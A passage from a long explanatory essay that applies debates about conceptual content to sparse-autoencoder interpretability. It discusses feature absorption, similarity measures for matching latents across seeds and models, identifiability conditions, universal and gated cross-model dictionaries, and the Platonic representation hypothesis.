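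SAEs are also poor at finding basic meanings because researchers train them separately. Gemma 2 2B has 78 SAEs, three for each layer, and each is likely to find many of the same features. If twenty of them have a feature for *fox*, we have to decide whether it counts as one part of "vixen" or twenty. Newer methods avoid this duplication by using a single set of features for all layers.

Absorption is a more serious problem, and it arises because SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time. Suppose an SAE has a latent for the name "Lily" and could also have one for women's names. Both would be active whenever "Lily" appears. Training therefore favours a second latent that represents women's names other than "Lily", so that only one has to be active. In the same way, an SAE with a latent for vixens could acquire one for foxes other than vixens. The *fox* latent would then be inactive on "vixen",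 and we would conclude that FOX is not part of VIXEN. Absorption is most likely where one concept falls entirely under another, which is also where we would look for analytic inferences.

The same pressure leads larger SAEs to merge features that a smaller one represents separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an SAE for three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, two must be active to represent a blue square, whereas with nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active.

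They tested whether real latents are compounds by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. The first SAE, trained on the language model GPT-2, had 49,152 latents. The second reconstructed their directions from 2,304 components, using about four for each latent, and accounted for 55% of the variance. When another model was given descriptions of a latent's components and had to pick the latent from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many latents therefore seem to have interpretable parts.

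The components, however, are of mixed kinds. Those of the latent for Albert Einstein include scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, and words that begin with a capital E. Those of the latent for rugby include sports, words that begin with R, and references to Ireland. Like the barn in the case of vixens, the connection with Ireland is something people believe and write about rugby, but hardly anyone would count it as part of what the word means. The decomposition lists Ireland alongside *sports* without marking this difference.

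Researchers have tried to get more basic features by changing how they train SAEs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains two SAEs together and penalises the first for latents that the second can easily rebuild. Matryoshka SAEs sort latents into groups and put more pressure on some groups than on others to be general. When Grindrod sampled one of these SAEs, the group under most pressure contained latents for forms of "to be", but also one for error handling in a particular kind of compiler. The group under least pressure included a latent for the word "the".

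### Features as further neighbours

Grindrod concludes that features are not parts of word meanings. If anything, a long list of features with no stated relations among them looks more like Fodor's atomism. Grindrod suggests that features are items of the same kind as words. Features with related meanings tend to have similar directions, so they have neighbours, as words do. We can therefore add them to the network of words and keep the differential view.

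A latent is a direction in a continuous space, and between any two directions there is a third. If every direction counts as a feature, there are infinitely many, and Grindrod finds it hard to see how they could form a network of separate points. The differential view therefore requires features to be countable. Grindrod answers this difficulty by arguing that most directions don't mean anything. We shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, or between the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, which lie close together in one of Anthropic's SAEs.

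The differential view requires gaps between features, and countability doesn't guarantee them. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but none of them has a nearest neighbour, because there is always another fraction between any two. Grindrod comes closer to the right condition when he adds that the space should be discrete, at least in part.

Gaps seem intuitively more plausible in some places than in others. We would expect to find *orange* and any number of other shades between *red* and *yellow*. There might even be a direction between Keller and Goodall for what they have in common, since one of the components of Einstein was *famous people*. Any particular SAE has gaps because its dictionary is finite, but a larger dictionary may fill them and give every feature new neighbours.

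### Principle and practice

Whoever builds a neighbour list makes several choices that no theory of meaning dictates. Grindrod and colleagues counted words within ten places of each other. Wendlandt and colleagues compared ten neighbours because longer lists gave similar results and took more computing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), however, finds that the measured similarity between text models' and image models' neighbour lists depends on how many neighbours are compared. If each list includes every item, the lists match perfectly whatever the models are like. The number of items to choose from matters too. Earlier evidence suggested that more capable language models match image models more closely, but this trend was much weaker with a million items.

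*The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, a reply to Fodor and Lepore, reports that many builders of language-processing systems would say a way of coding words needs no defence except that the system works. Grindrod and colleagues take a similar view of communication, and don't say how much two people's word neighbours must overlap for them to understand each other. Perhaps understanding comes in degrees, and we notice a failure only when it causes trouble, as when a guest who said he likes peas is served marrowfat peas for dinner. Or perhaps there is a threshold, which we could find by observing when people complain.

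Standard tests can show which of two spaces is more useful, but people decide the correct answers, and some of the tests are about whether one sentence entails another. When we choose a space because it does well on those, we rely on inferences that people already accept, without asking which are constitutive. A space could score well by capturing common knowledge about foxes along with the meaning of "fox".

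Practical choices of this kind are a smaller problem for the differential view than for the feature composition view. The differential view counts relations of every sort without separating meaning from belief, and these choices affect only how finely we measure those relations. Two researchers who use the same vocabulary and the same number of neighbours can compare any two models and get the same answer, though that answer is about similar use, not inference.

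The feature composition view is attractive only if some features really are parts of a word's meaning and the rest are not. Leask and colleagues found no size of sparse autoencoder that lists all the basic features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. This is sensible for steering a model or predicting its behaviour, but it makes the parts of the meaning of "vixen" depend on the task.

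## When two sparse-autoencoder latents count as the same feature

Suppose two researchers each train an SAE on the same layer of the same model, using the same text but a different random seed to set the starting values. Each finds a latent and labels it "fox". This is the simplest case in which to ask whether two latents capture the same feature. Both are directions in one activation space, so we can measure the angle between them, and we can run the same sentences through both SAEs. If it is still unclear whether the latents match, the problem must come from the SAEs or from what we mean by "the same".

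### Three criteria

A latent has a direction d, which we scale to length 1, and a strength h(x) ≥ 0 on each input x. It adds h(x)d to the reconstruction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of how similar two latents are. In the formulas, E stands for the average over inputs.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
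| Decoder similarity | directions | d₁ · d₂ |
| Activation similarity | strengths on the same inputs | E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²]) |
| Causal similarity | effects on the model's output | E[e₁ · e₂] / √(E[\|e₁\|²] E[\|e₂\|²]) |

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two latents' decoder directions. For (2, 2, 1)/3 and (3, 4, 0)/5, it is 14/15, or about 0.93. Activation similarity is the cosine between their lists of activation strengths, with one entry per input. If two latents have strengths 3, 4, 0 and 4, 3, 0 on three sentences, their activation similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For causal similarity, we subtract h(x)d from the layer's activation, let the later layers run, and record the change in the output, e(x). The output might be the score the model gives each possible next word.

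Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two measures can disagree completely even when the SAE rebuilds every activation exactly. Suppose a layer represents only foxes, along one direction with varying strength. One latent is active when the strength is 2 or less, and another when it is above 2. Together they rebuild every activation. They have the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active on the same input, so their activation similarity is 0.

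For the opposite case, suppose the farmer's diary mentions foxes exactly when it mentions the barn. Suppose also that the layer represents foxes and the barn along perpendicular directions, always with equal strength, and that the SAE has a latent for each. The two latents then have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

In both examples the two latents belong to one dictionary, so they aren't alternative versions of one latent. But they still make it harder to match latents across two SAEs. If two seeds both produced the first dictionary, all four cross-seed pairings of these latents would have a decoder similarity of 1, so we couldn't use decoder directions to tell which latent corresponds to which. In the second example, the same would be true of activation similarity.

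Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other two measures if the rest of the model is linear, meaning that it turns an activation a into the output Wa + b for some fixed matrix W and vector b. Subtracting h₁d₁ from the activation then changes the output by −h₁Wd₁. When we put this into the formula, the strengths and the directions separate into two factors:

> causal similarity = activation similarity × the cosine of the angle between Wd₁ and Wd₂

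So the causal similarity of two latents can't exceed their activation similarity. The two fox latents in the first example have a causal similarity of 0, although each has the same kind of effect when active.

The formula doesn't include decoder similarity itself, because W can change the angle between two directions. It may send perpendicular directions to the same output, or discard what two similar directions have in common. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if W uses only the second number, they push the output in opposite directions.

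The later layers of a real network aren't linear, and removing the same direction can have different effects on different inputs. So the formula is at best an approximation, and it is more accurate when the removals are small.

### One latent in one SAE, several in another

All three measures compare latents in pairs, but SAEs often divide the same information differently. In splitting, several latents in one SAE together cover what a single latent covers in another. Suppose one SAE has a single "fox" latent, and another has one latent for foxes in the wild and one for foxes in stories. Suppose also that both of these have the same direction as the "fox" latent and the same strength as it wherever they are active.

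A latent's energy is the average of its squared strength, E[h²]. Let the original's energy be 1, with 0.8 coming from wild foxes and 0.2 from foxes in stories. Wherever the wild-fox latent is active, it has the same strength as the original, so the average product of their strengths is 0.8. Their activation similarity is therefore 0.8/√(1 × 0.8) = √0.8, or about 0.89. The story latent's similarity to the original is √0.2, or about 0.45.

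If we allow each latent only one partner, we match the original with the wild-fox latent and report that the story latent has no counterpart. That is misleading, because the second SAE represents exactly what the first one does.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding how to move a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent gets mass equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. A plan moves all the mass from the first SAE's latents to the second's, so that each receives exactly its share. Moving one unit of mass between two latents adds a penalty of 2(1 − similarity), so the plan with the smallest total penalty moves mass between similar latents as far as the shares allow.

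| From "fox" to | Similarity | Share of mass | Cost per unit | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wild foxes | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| foxes in stories | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The shares recover the split, but the total cost is 0.39 even though no information has been lost. The smaller latent contributes more than half of that cost.

In this isolated example, however, the energies alone determine the shares. The mass has no other latents to go to, so any similarity measure would give 0.8 and 0.2. In a full dictionary, the same mass could go to any of thousands of latents. The example shows how to read a plan, but it isn't evidence that the method will find splits in practice.

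The measure does affect the plan in absorption, where a "fox" latent is inactive on vixens because a "vixen" latent also represents what the "fox" latent would. Suppose this happens in the second SAE, while in the first both latents are active on vixens. A penalty on the sum of the strengths encourages absorption. If the two latents in the first SAE each have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the sum is 2, but a single latent pointing between them needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41).

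Suppose vixens account for 30% of the original "fox" latent's energy, and the two original latents have proportional strengths on vixens. If costs are based on activation similarity, the lowest-cost plan sends 70% of the original "fox" latent's mass to the remaining "fox" latent and 30% to the absorbing latent. All of the original "vixen" latent's mass goes to the absorbing latent, because those two latents are active on exactly the same inputs.

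Costs based on causal similarity can reverse this. In an example from Suvorikova and colleagues, the general latent raises an output and the specific one lowers it. The general latent contributes more where they overlap, so the absorbing latent raises the output. In our terms, the original "vixen" latent and the absorbing latent now have opposite effects and a causal similarity of −1. The lowest-cost plan therefore sends the original's mass to the remaining "fox" latent, which is never active at the same time as the original. The counterpart of "vixen" therefore depends on whether we compare latents by when they are active or by what they do.

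### SAEs that differ only in seed or width

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They matched each latent in one SAE to a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the decoder directions and the encoder directions, which determine how strongly a latent responds to an activation. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

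SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who looked only at the other SAE would have missed a clear feature. However, latents that appeared in more SAEs tended to be more interpretable.

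These percentages also depend on the SAEs' training. Overlap rose with longer training, and it was higher for SAEs that penalise the sum of latent strengths than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, using smaller SAEs with the sum penalty on GPT-2.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This result doesn't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, given the matching criterion, the smaller SAEs and the different model.

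Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as stable ones. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones did. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

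Few of the unstable latents reappeared individually, but as a group they spanned a similar region of the activation space in each SAE. Different seeds seem to divide the same region along different directions. If so, the SAEs share structure that we will miss if we compare latents one at a time.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds overlapped less as the number of latents increased. This counts against the idea that a large enough SAE would settle on the model's true features. SAEs of different widths are even harder to compare, because one latent in a small SAE may correspond to several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues used decoder similarity to match latents across widths.

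Suvorikova and colleagues found that agreement between seeds also depends on the inputs. They trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on a tiny model of children's stories. The average transport cost between these same SAEs was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. They found no clear difference of this kind in three larger models with ten seeds.

Another difficulty is that two latents can overlap unequally, whereas identity must hold in both directions. Two latents from the tiny model both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. We can say how much two such latents overlap, but we would have to choose a threshold to call them the same or different.

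### Removing a latent and its match

If two latents capture the same feature, removing either one should change the model in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and used decoder direction to match each latent with one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

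For each matched pair, Li removed the first latent and recorded the change in the network's output, then did the same for the second. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

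These passes are very unlikely to be accidents, because when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, none of the shuffled pairs passed in any setting. In the table, the pass rate also seems to depend on width. In the setting where Li developed the test, DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of latents raised this to 70%.

Li chose the limit of one half, and a stricter or looser one changes the percentages but not the order of the settings. More importantly, similar directions weren't enough. At layer 6, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, close to what Paulo and Belrose required of a shared latent, but 208 of those pairs failed.

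We can see why from the error at the layer itself, before the later layers run. This is the squared difference between what the two latents add, divided by the squared size of what the first adds. If c is the decoder similarity, ρ the activation similarity, and r the ratio of the second latent's overall strength to the first's, the error is:

> 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose the latents are equally strong, so r = 1, and both similarities are 0.9. The squared error is then 2 − 2(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.38. Li's limit of one half corresponds to a squared error of 0.25, so the pair fails even though each similarity looks high. The two similarities are multiplied, as activation similarity and the transformed cosine are in the formula for causal similarity.

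After seeing the first results, Li tried using this error to predict which pairs would pass. The prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that used only the encoder and decoder cosines. The prediction can't entirely replace the test, though. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on new images, so the later layers must have magnified a small difference.

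Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. If it did, combining several latents from the second SAE should have reproduced the effect of the first latent. Li tried a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents, but in the third setting this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852.

Li's results come from image networks, so we can't assume that the percentages apply to language models. The results also don't show whether the latents that pass have the same content. Li tried to name the latents by the kinds of object they responded to, but could name fewer than one in ten using the labels on the photographs.

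### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Matching would be less necessary if training always produced the same dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when this must happen. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to produce nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

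Two SAEs can have the same directions and still give them different strengths on the same activation. Suppose both have a dictionary containing directions for "fox", "female" and "vixen". One SAE can rebuild the toy activation for a vixen, (2, 5, 4), using "fox" with strength 6 and "female" with strength 3, while the other uses "vixen" alone, with strength √45, or about 6.7.

Nelson and colleagues then prove that the directions and strengths are nearly unique if four conditions hold:

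1. **Accurate reconstruction.** The SAEs rebuild almost every activation with very little error.
2. **Distinct directions.** If we take the latents that are active on any two inputs and add them up with any strengths z, the squared length of the sum stays between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the sum of the squared strengths, for some small δ. If the directions were perpendicular, the two would be equal.
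3. **Varied combinations.** No two latents always occur together. For every latent, there must be pairs of inputs on which it is the only active latent they share.
4. **Varied strengths.** Within each combination of latents, the strengths vary freely over some range.

As the reconstruction error approaches zero, the remaining differences between the SAEs do too.

The vixen dictionary violates the second condition. If we add "fox" with strength 6 and "female" with strength 3, then subtract "vixen" with strength 6.7, the result has length zero, although the squared strengths add up to 90.

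The third condition is needed because, in the diary where foxes and the barn always appear together, a single latent pointing between them would rebuild the activations just as well as two separate ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method that only tries to rebuild activations can reliably separate features that always occur together.

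Because of the third condition, the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that represents an entailment by having one latent active whenever another is. Suppose an SAE has latents for "fox" and "mammal", and "mammal" is active whenever "fox" is. Any two inputs about foxes then share both latents, so "fox" is never the only latent two inputs share, as the condition requires. If the "fox" latent has absorbed "mammal", the dictionary might satisfy the condition, but the entailment no longer shows up as two latents being active together.

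Nelson and colleagues also compared standard TopK SAEs with a modified version designed to meet the conditions more closely. It allows negative strengths, penalises directions that are too similar, and computes the strengths in several steps. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity | Overlap |
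|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial | standard | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| artificial | modified | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | modified | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | standard | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | modified | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The artificial data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions. On this data, the modified SAEs came very close to a unique solution, as the theorem predicts. On the real networks, they reconstructed the activations slightly better than the standard SAEs but overlapped less with one another. Allowing negative strengths without the other two changes gave the highest overlap on Pythia-160M, 0.631, and adding the penalty on similar directions lowered it to 0.526.

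So SAEs on real networks don't yet meet the first condition, and we have reason to doubt that they meet the third wherever one feature entails another. Such SAEs could still agree, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle for the modified version is that training fails to find the best solution. But they checked the second condition only as an average, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the largest departures, so better training might not be enough.

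### Measures and constitutive inferences

Choosing a similarity measure is like choosing constitutive inferences, because two latents can agree in some ways and differ in others, and we have to decide which ways count before we can call them the same. Activation similarity concerns what makes a latent active, much as an introduction rule concerns what a sentence can be inferred from. A latent's effects correspond roughly to an elimination rule. Causal similarity combines the two, because it compares latents' effects on the same inputs.

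However, these measures don't make the finer selection that inferentialists need, because each includes every relation of its kind, whether or not we would call it part of a concept. Suppose one latent is active on all vixens and another only on vixens near the barn, equally strongly where both are active. If 95% of the vixens in the farmer's diary are near the barn, the activation similarity on the diary is √0.95, or about 0.97. If only 1% of the vixens in the zoologist's papers are near the barn, the similarity on those papers is √0.01, or 0.1. The barn looks like part of the feature only on the diary, so the selection depends on our choice of inputs, as it did when we compared networks on photographs from the farm.

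The comparison fails in other respects. An inferentialist who asks whether the inference to "mammal" is constitutive usually expects a single answer, whereas researchers can use different measures of similarity between latents for different purposes without contradicting one another. They can use activation similarity to predict when a latent will respond, but they need to compare effects if they want to make the same edit with another SAE. Experiments like Li's can show that a measure gives the wrong answer about edits, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an inference is constitutive.

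The measures also avoid the circularity that ruled out the crude similarity score, because we can calculate all three from activations and outputs without knowing what any latent represents. For the same reason, a high score doesn't settle what the latents represent. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the shares in their transport plans don't by themselves establish that two latents mean the same thing.

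The most basic difference is that the farmer and the zoologist are two thinkers, whereas both SAEs describe one model. The farmer and the zoologist may have different concepts if they draw different inferences. Two SAEs that disagree are different descriptions of the same activations, like McCullagh's two manuals for the same kitchen appliance. When 58% of the latents in one SAE have no counterpart in another, we learn how much of the description depends on the seed, but not how many concepts the model has.

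## Comparing concepts between models with different activation spaces

Two SAEs trained on one model describe the same activation space, so we can measure the angle between a latent in one and a latent in the other. We can't do this directly for SAEs trained on different models. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the angle is undefined. If they have the same number, we can calculate an angle, but it is meaningless because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Listing one network's neurons in a different order would change the angle without changing how the network works. To compare directions across models, we first have to learn a map from one space to the other.

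Activation similarity doesn't need such a map, as long as both models can take the same inputs. Causal similarity doesn't need one either if the outputs are comparable, as when two language models score the same list of possible next words. An image model and a language model don't share inputs, so researchers usually pair photographs with their captions. In that case, people have already decided which photographs and sentences are about the same thing.

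### One dictionary for several models

Even SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features, which makes it hard to train one on each model separately and match their features afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one dictionary for three image models at once. DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from images with accompanying text, and ViT from images labelled by category.

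Their universal SAE has 6,144 latents. Each model has its own encoder, and each latent has a separate direction in each model. Training repeats four steps:

1. Show the same images to all the models, and pick one model at random.
2. Use that model's encoder to turn its activations into latent strengths, keeping only the strongest few.
3. Multiply those strengths by each model's own directions, to rebuild the activations of all three models.
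4. Add up the three reconstruction errors, and adjust the chosen model's encoder and directions to reduce the total.

Suppose the "fox" latent has the direction (2, 2, 1)/3 in model A and (3, 4)/5 in model B. If A's encoder gives the latent a strength of 6 on a photograph, the SAE predicts (4, 4, 2) for A and (3.6, 4.8) for B. The prediction for B will be accurate only if A's activation contains information about something that B's activation depends on.

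Thasarathan and colleagues found that, on images held out of training, the latent strengths from one model predicted the activations of the others better than guessing the average did. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, and many others were active mainly in two. But a latent could be active equally often in two models while responding to foxes in one and barns in the other. A stricter test counts how often a latent is active in all three models on the same part of the same image. This happened 50–80% of the time for the hundred or so latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, and less often for the rest.

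Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.63 between a latent's importance and how often it was active in all three models at once. But we should expect some correlation anyway, because importance depends on average strength, and latents that are active more often tend to have a higher average.

A few latents were active almost only in one model. Those for DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. This fits DINOv2's training, which compared different crops of the same picture. Some of SigLIP's responded to written text.

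### Shared and private directions

In a universal SAE, "fox" still has a different direction in each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted each latent to have the same direction for all models. They first multiply each model's activations by a fixed random matrix so that they all have the same number of entries. This roughly preserves the distances within each model but doesn't align one model with another. A single encoder then processes the resulting activations from all the models.

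Each latent also has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that divides the latent's strength between a shared dictionary and the model's private one. If a latent has strength 6 and a gate of 0.9, then 5.4 goes to the shared direction and 0.6 to the private one.

| | Universal SAE | Gated-bottleneck SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | one per model | one for all models |
| Directions of a latent | one per model | one shared, and one private per model |
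| What ties the models together | strengths from one model must rebuild all of them | a penalty if shared strengths differ between models on the same image |

Training also penalises the SAE's error when it uses only the shared dictionary, to keep it from relying mainly on the private ones. It also pushes the gates towards 0 or 1.

Zhu and Luo tested this on the same three image models. They measured how much of the variation in activations each part explains, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The shared dictionary alone scored 0.54, the private ones alone 0.11, and both together 0.60.

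The shared score of 0.54 is impressive, but it suggests that the three models partly rely on different latents within the shared dictionary. If they gave an image the same strength on every shared latent, the dictionary would rebuild the same vector for all three. The best single vector is the average of the three activations, which accounts for only a third of the variation if the activations are unrelated. They do seem nearly unrelated, because when Zhu and Luo used one model's projected activation to look for the same image in another model, they did hardly better than chance. Searches using the shared reconstructions found the right image far more often than chance, though still rarely, so the models agree to some extent.

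Zhu and Luo compare their gated method's score of 0.54 with the 0.20 that a universal SAE scored in their tests when it predicted one model's activations from another's. The two scores measure different things, because the gated method's encoder receives the same activation it has to reconstruct.

They also tried the dictionary on CLIP, a model it had not been trained on, after learning a linear map from CLIP's activations to the common space. The shared directions scored about 0.5. Adding new private directions for CLIP raised the total to 0.83, so CLIP-specific features mattered much more than the first experiment suggested.

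Which parts of two systems' representations count as shared or private depends on how strongly training pushes the gates. This is the selection problem again, because Zhu and Luo acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose that strength, and researchers adjust it by trial and error.

### Whether the models or only the dictionary share a concept

Thasarathan and colleagues write that a universal SAE "imposes concept alignment", but training changes only the SAE, not the three models. If the models had nothing in common, no dictionary could predict one model's activations from another's on new images. The successful predictions are therefore evidence that the models share information.

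Shared latents in a universal SAE are weaker evidence that two models divide information into the same concepts. If foxes and the barn always appear together in the photographs, the SAE can use one latent for both, with a fox direction in model A and a barn direction in model B. It will reconstruct both models' activations perfectly, and the latent will wrongly indicate a shared concept.

Something like this may have happened with a latent that responded to brown grass in all three models. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image that would activate the latent as strongly as possible. For some of the models, the image included birds. We could say that the models share a concept of brown grass and that some of them associate it with birds, or that they have slightly different concepts. The SAE has one latent either way, so we can't use it to choose between these descriptions.

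We can also check whether the universal latents appear when each model has its own SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues found matches for 38% of the latents in ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. These low figures are hard to interpret. Separately trained SAEs often fail to match each other even on one model, so a latent without a match wasn't necessarily created by joint training. The latents that were most often active in all three models at once were more likely to have a match, which is some evidence that joint training didn't create them.

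*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers might mean by alignment. Let a and b be the activations of models A and B on the same input. An encoder E turns activations into latent strengths, and a decoder D turns strengths back into activations.

- **Translation:** D_B(E_A(a)) = b. If we encode A's activation and decode it with B's directions, we get B's activation.
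- **Concept consistency:** E_A(a) = E_B(b). The two models give every latent the same strength.

If B's SAE is exact, meaning D_B(E_B(b)) = b, then consistency guarantees translation, because decoding the same strengths gives the same result. The converse holds only if different sets of strengths always decode to different activations. That condition fails in the toy dictionary where "fox" and "female" together add up to the same activation as "vixen" alone. If A's encoder uses "fox" and "female" and B's uses "vixen", the translation is perfect even though the two models have no active latent in common.

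Dhimoila and colleagues report that in practice, too, either property can occur without the other. They criticise crosscoders, another kind of SAE for several models, on these grounds. A crosscoder adds together the strengths from all the models' encoders to get one common code, so every model has the same code even if the separate encoders don't agree at all.

Their own method gives each model a separate code and penalises both differences between the codes and errors in translation. To test whether the matches were meaningful to people, they showed volunteers the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model or type of data, and asked which of two other sets of images came from that latent's counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned latents as for latents from SAEs trained without alignment.

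They also tried to align the codes without pairing the inputs, by requiring only that the strengths have the same overall distribution in both models. On real data this failed to match individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data corrected this. So we don't need many shared inputs to compare two models, but we do seem to need some.

### An inventory of concepts fixed in advance

Another way to avoid matching latents is to choose the concepts first and look for each of them in both models. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) does this with programming languages, whose grammar provides a list of concepts, such as the *for* loop. It covers 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, using two language models for writing code, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek.

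For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it but varied in other ways, and recorded which neurons were active on all of them. For the concept of a for loop, some of these neurons might respond only to the word "for", so Wilam also wrote prompts in which the word appeared outside a loop, such as in a comment, and removed the neurons that were active on all of those too. If 200 neurons are active on all the loop prompts and 150 of them are also active on all the comment prompts, 50 remain, and the concept fraction is 50/200, or 0.25.

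The concepts with high fractions were largely the same in both models. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But these neurons were most distinctive at different depths. The fractions peaked at around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen's model, and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek's. Each model used roughly the same layers for both programming languages.

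The layer where a concept's neurons stand out is a fact about the vehicle, so this difference is no reason to say that the models have different concepts. The concept also becomes available before that layer. In Qwen's model, a simple classifier could tell the construct from the bare word with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer.

The agreement between the rankings is limited evidence of shared concepts. It shows that if *import* has many neurons of its own in one model, it probably does in the other, but not that those neurons have the same function in both. Wilam thinks the fraction depends largely on how ambiguous a keyword is, and both models learned from code with the same ambiguities. Wilam also tested whether switching the neurons off had the expected effect, but only for Python in Qwen's model. Of the seven concepts reported, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and *break*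 failed.

The relations between the concepts also differ between the models. In Qwen's model, nine keywords related to Rust's type system have strongly overlapping sets of neurons. On average, two of these sets share 53.5% of their combined neurons, compared with 11.2% for keywords chosen at random. Wilam found no such group in DeepSeek's model. Someone who thinks a concept depends on its relations to other concepts could therefore accept that both models have circuits for all nine keywords but deny that they share the concepts.

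This approach depends on having a list of concepts. Python's grammar defines exactly what counts as a *for* loop, but for "fox" we would have to write the list and the test prompts ourselves, and the prompts would reflect our own view of what belongs to the concept.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most comparisons between models give a single similarity score for two whole spaces, as Laakso and Cottrell did for their colour networks, and don't look for particular concepts. The best-known claim based on such scores is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that as image models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways, because they are all approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the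 shadows of things, with photographs and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes the main experiment, in which Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five image models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models, then compared the arrangements of their activations. More capable models had more similar arrangements. This similarity was hard to explain by quirks of a common training set, because the models had learned from different kinds of data.

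Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four authors, objected that these captions were written to contain much the same information as the pictures, whereas most of what we see is harder to put into words. If he is right, the experiment shows that the models represent what pictures and captions have in common in similar ways, but we can't generalise to everything that either kind of model represents.

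### Why scores rise with the size of the model

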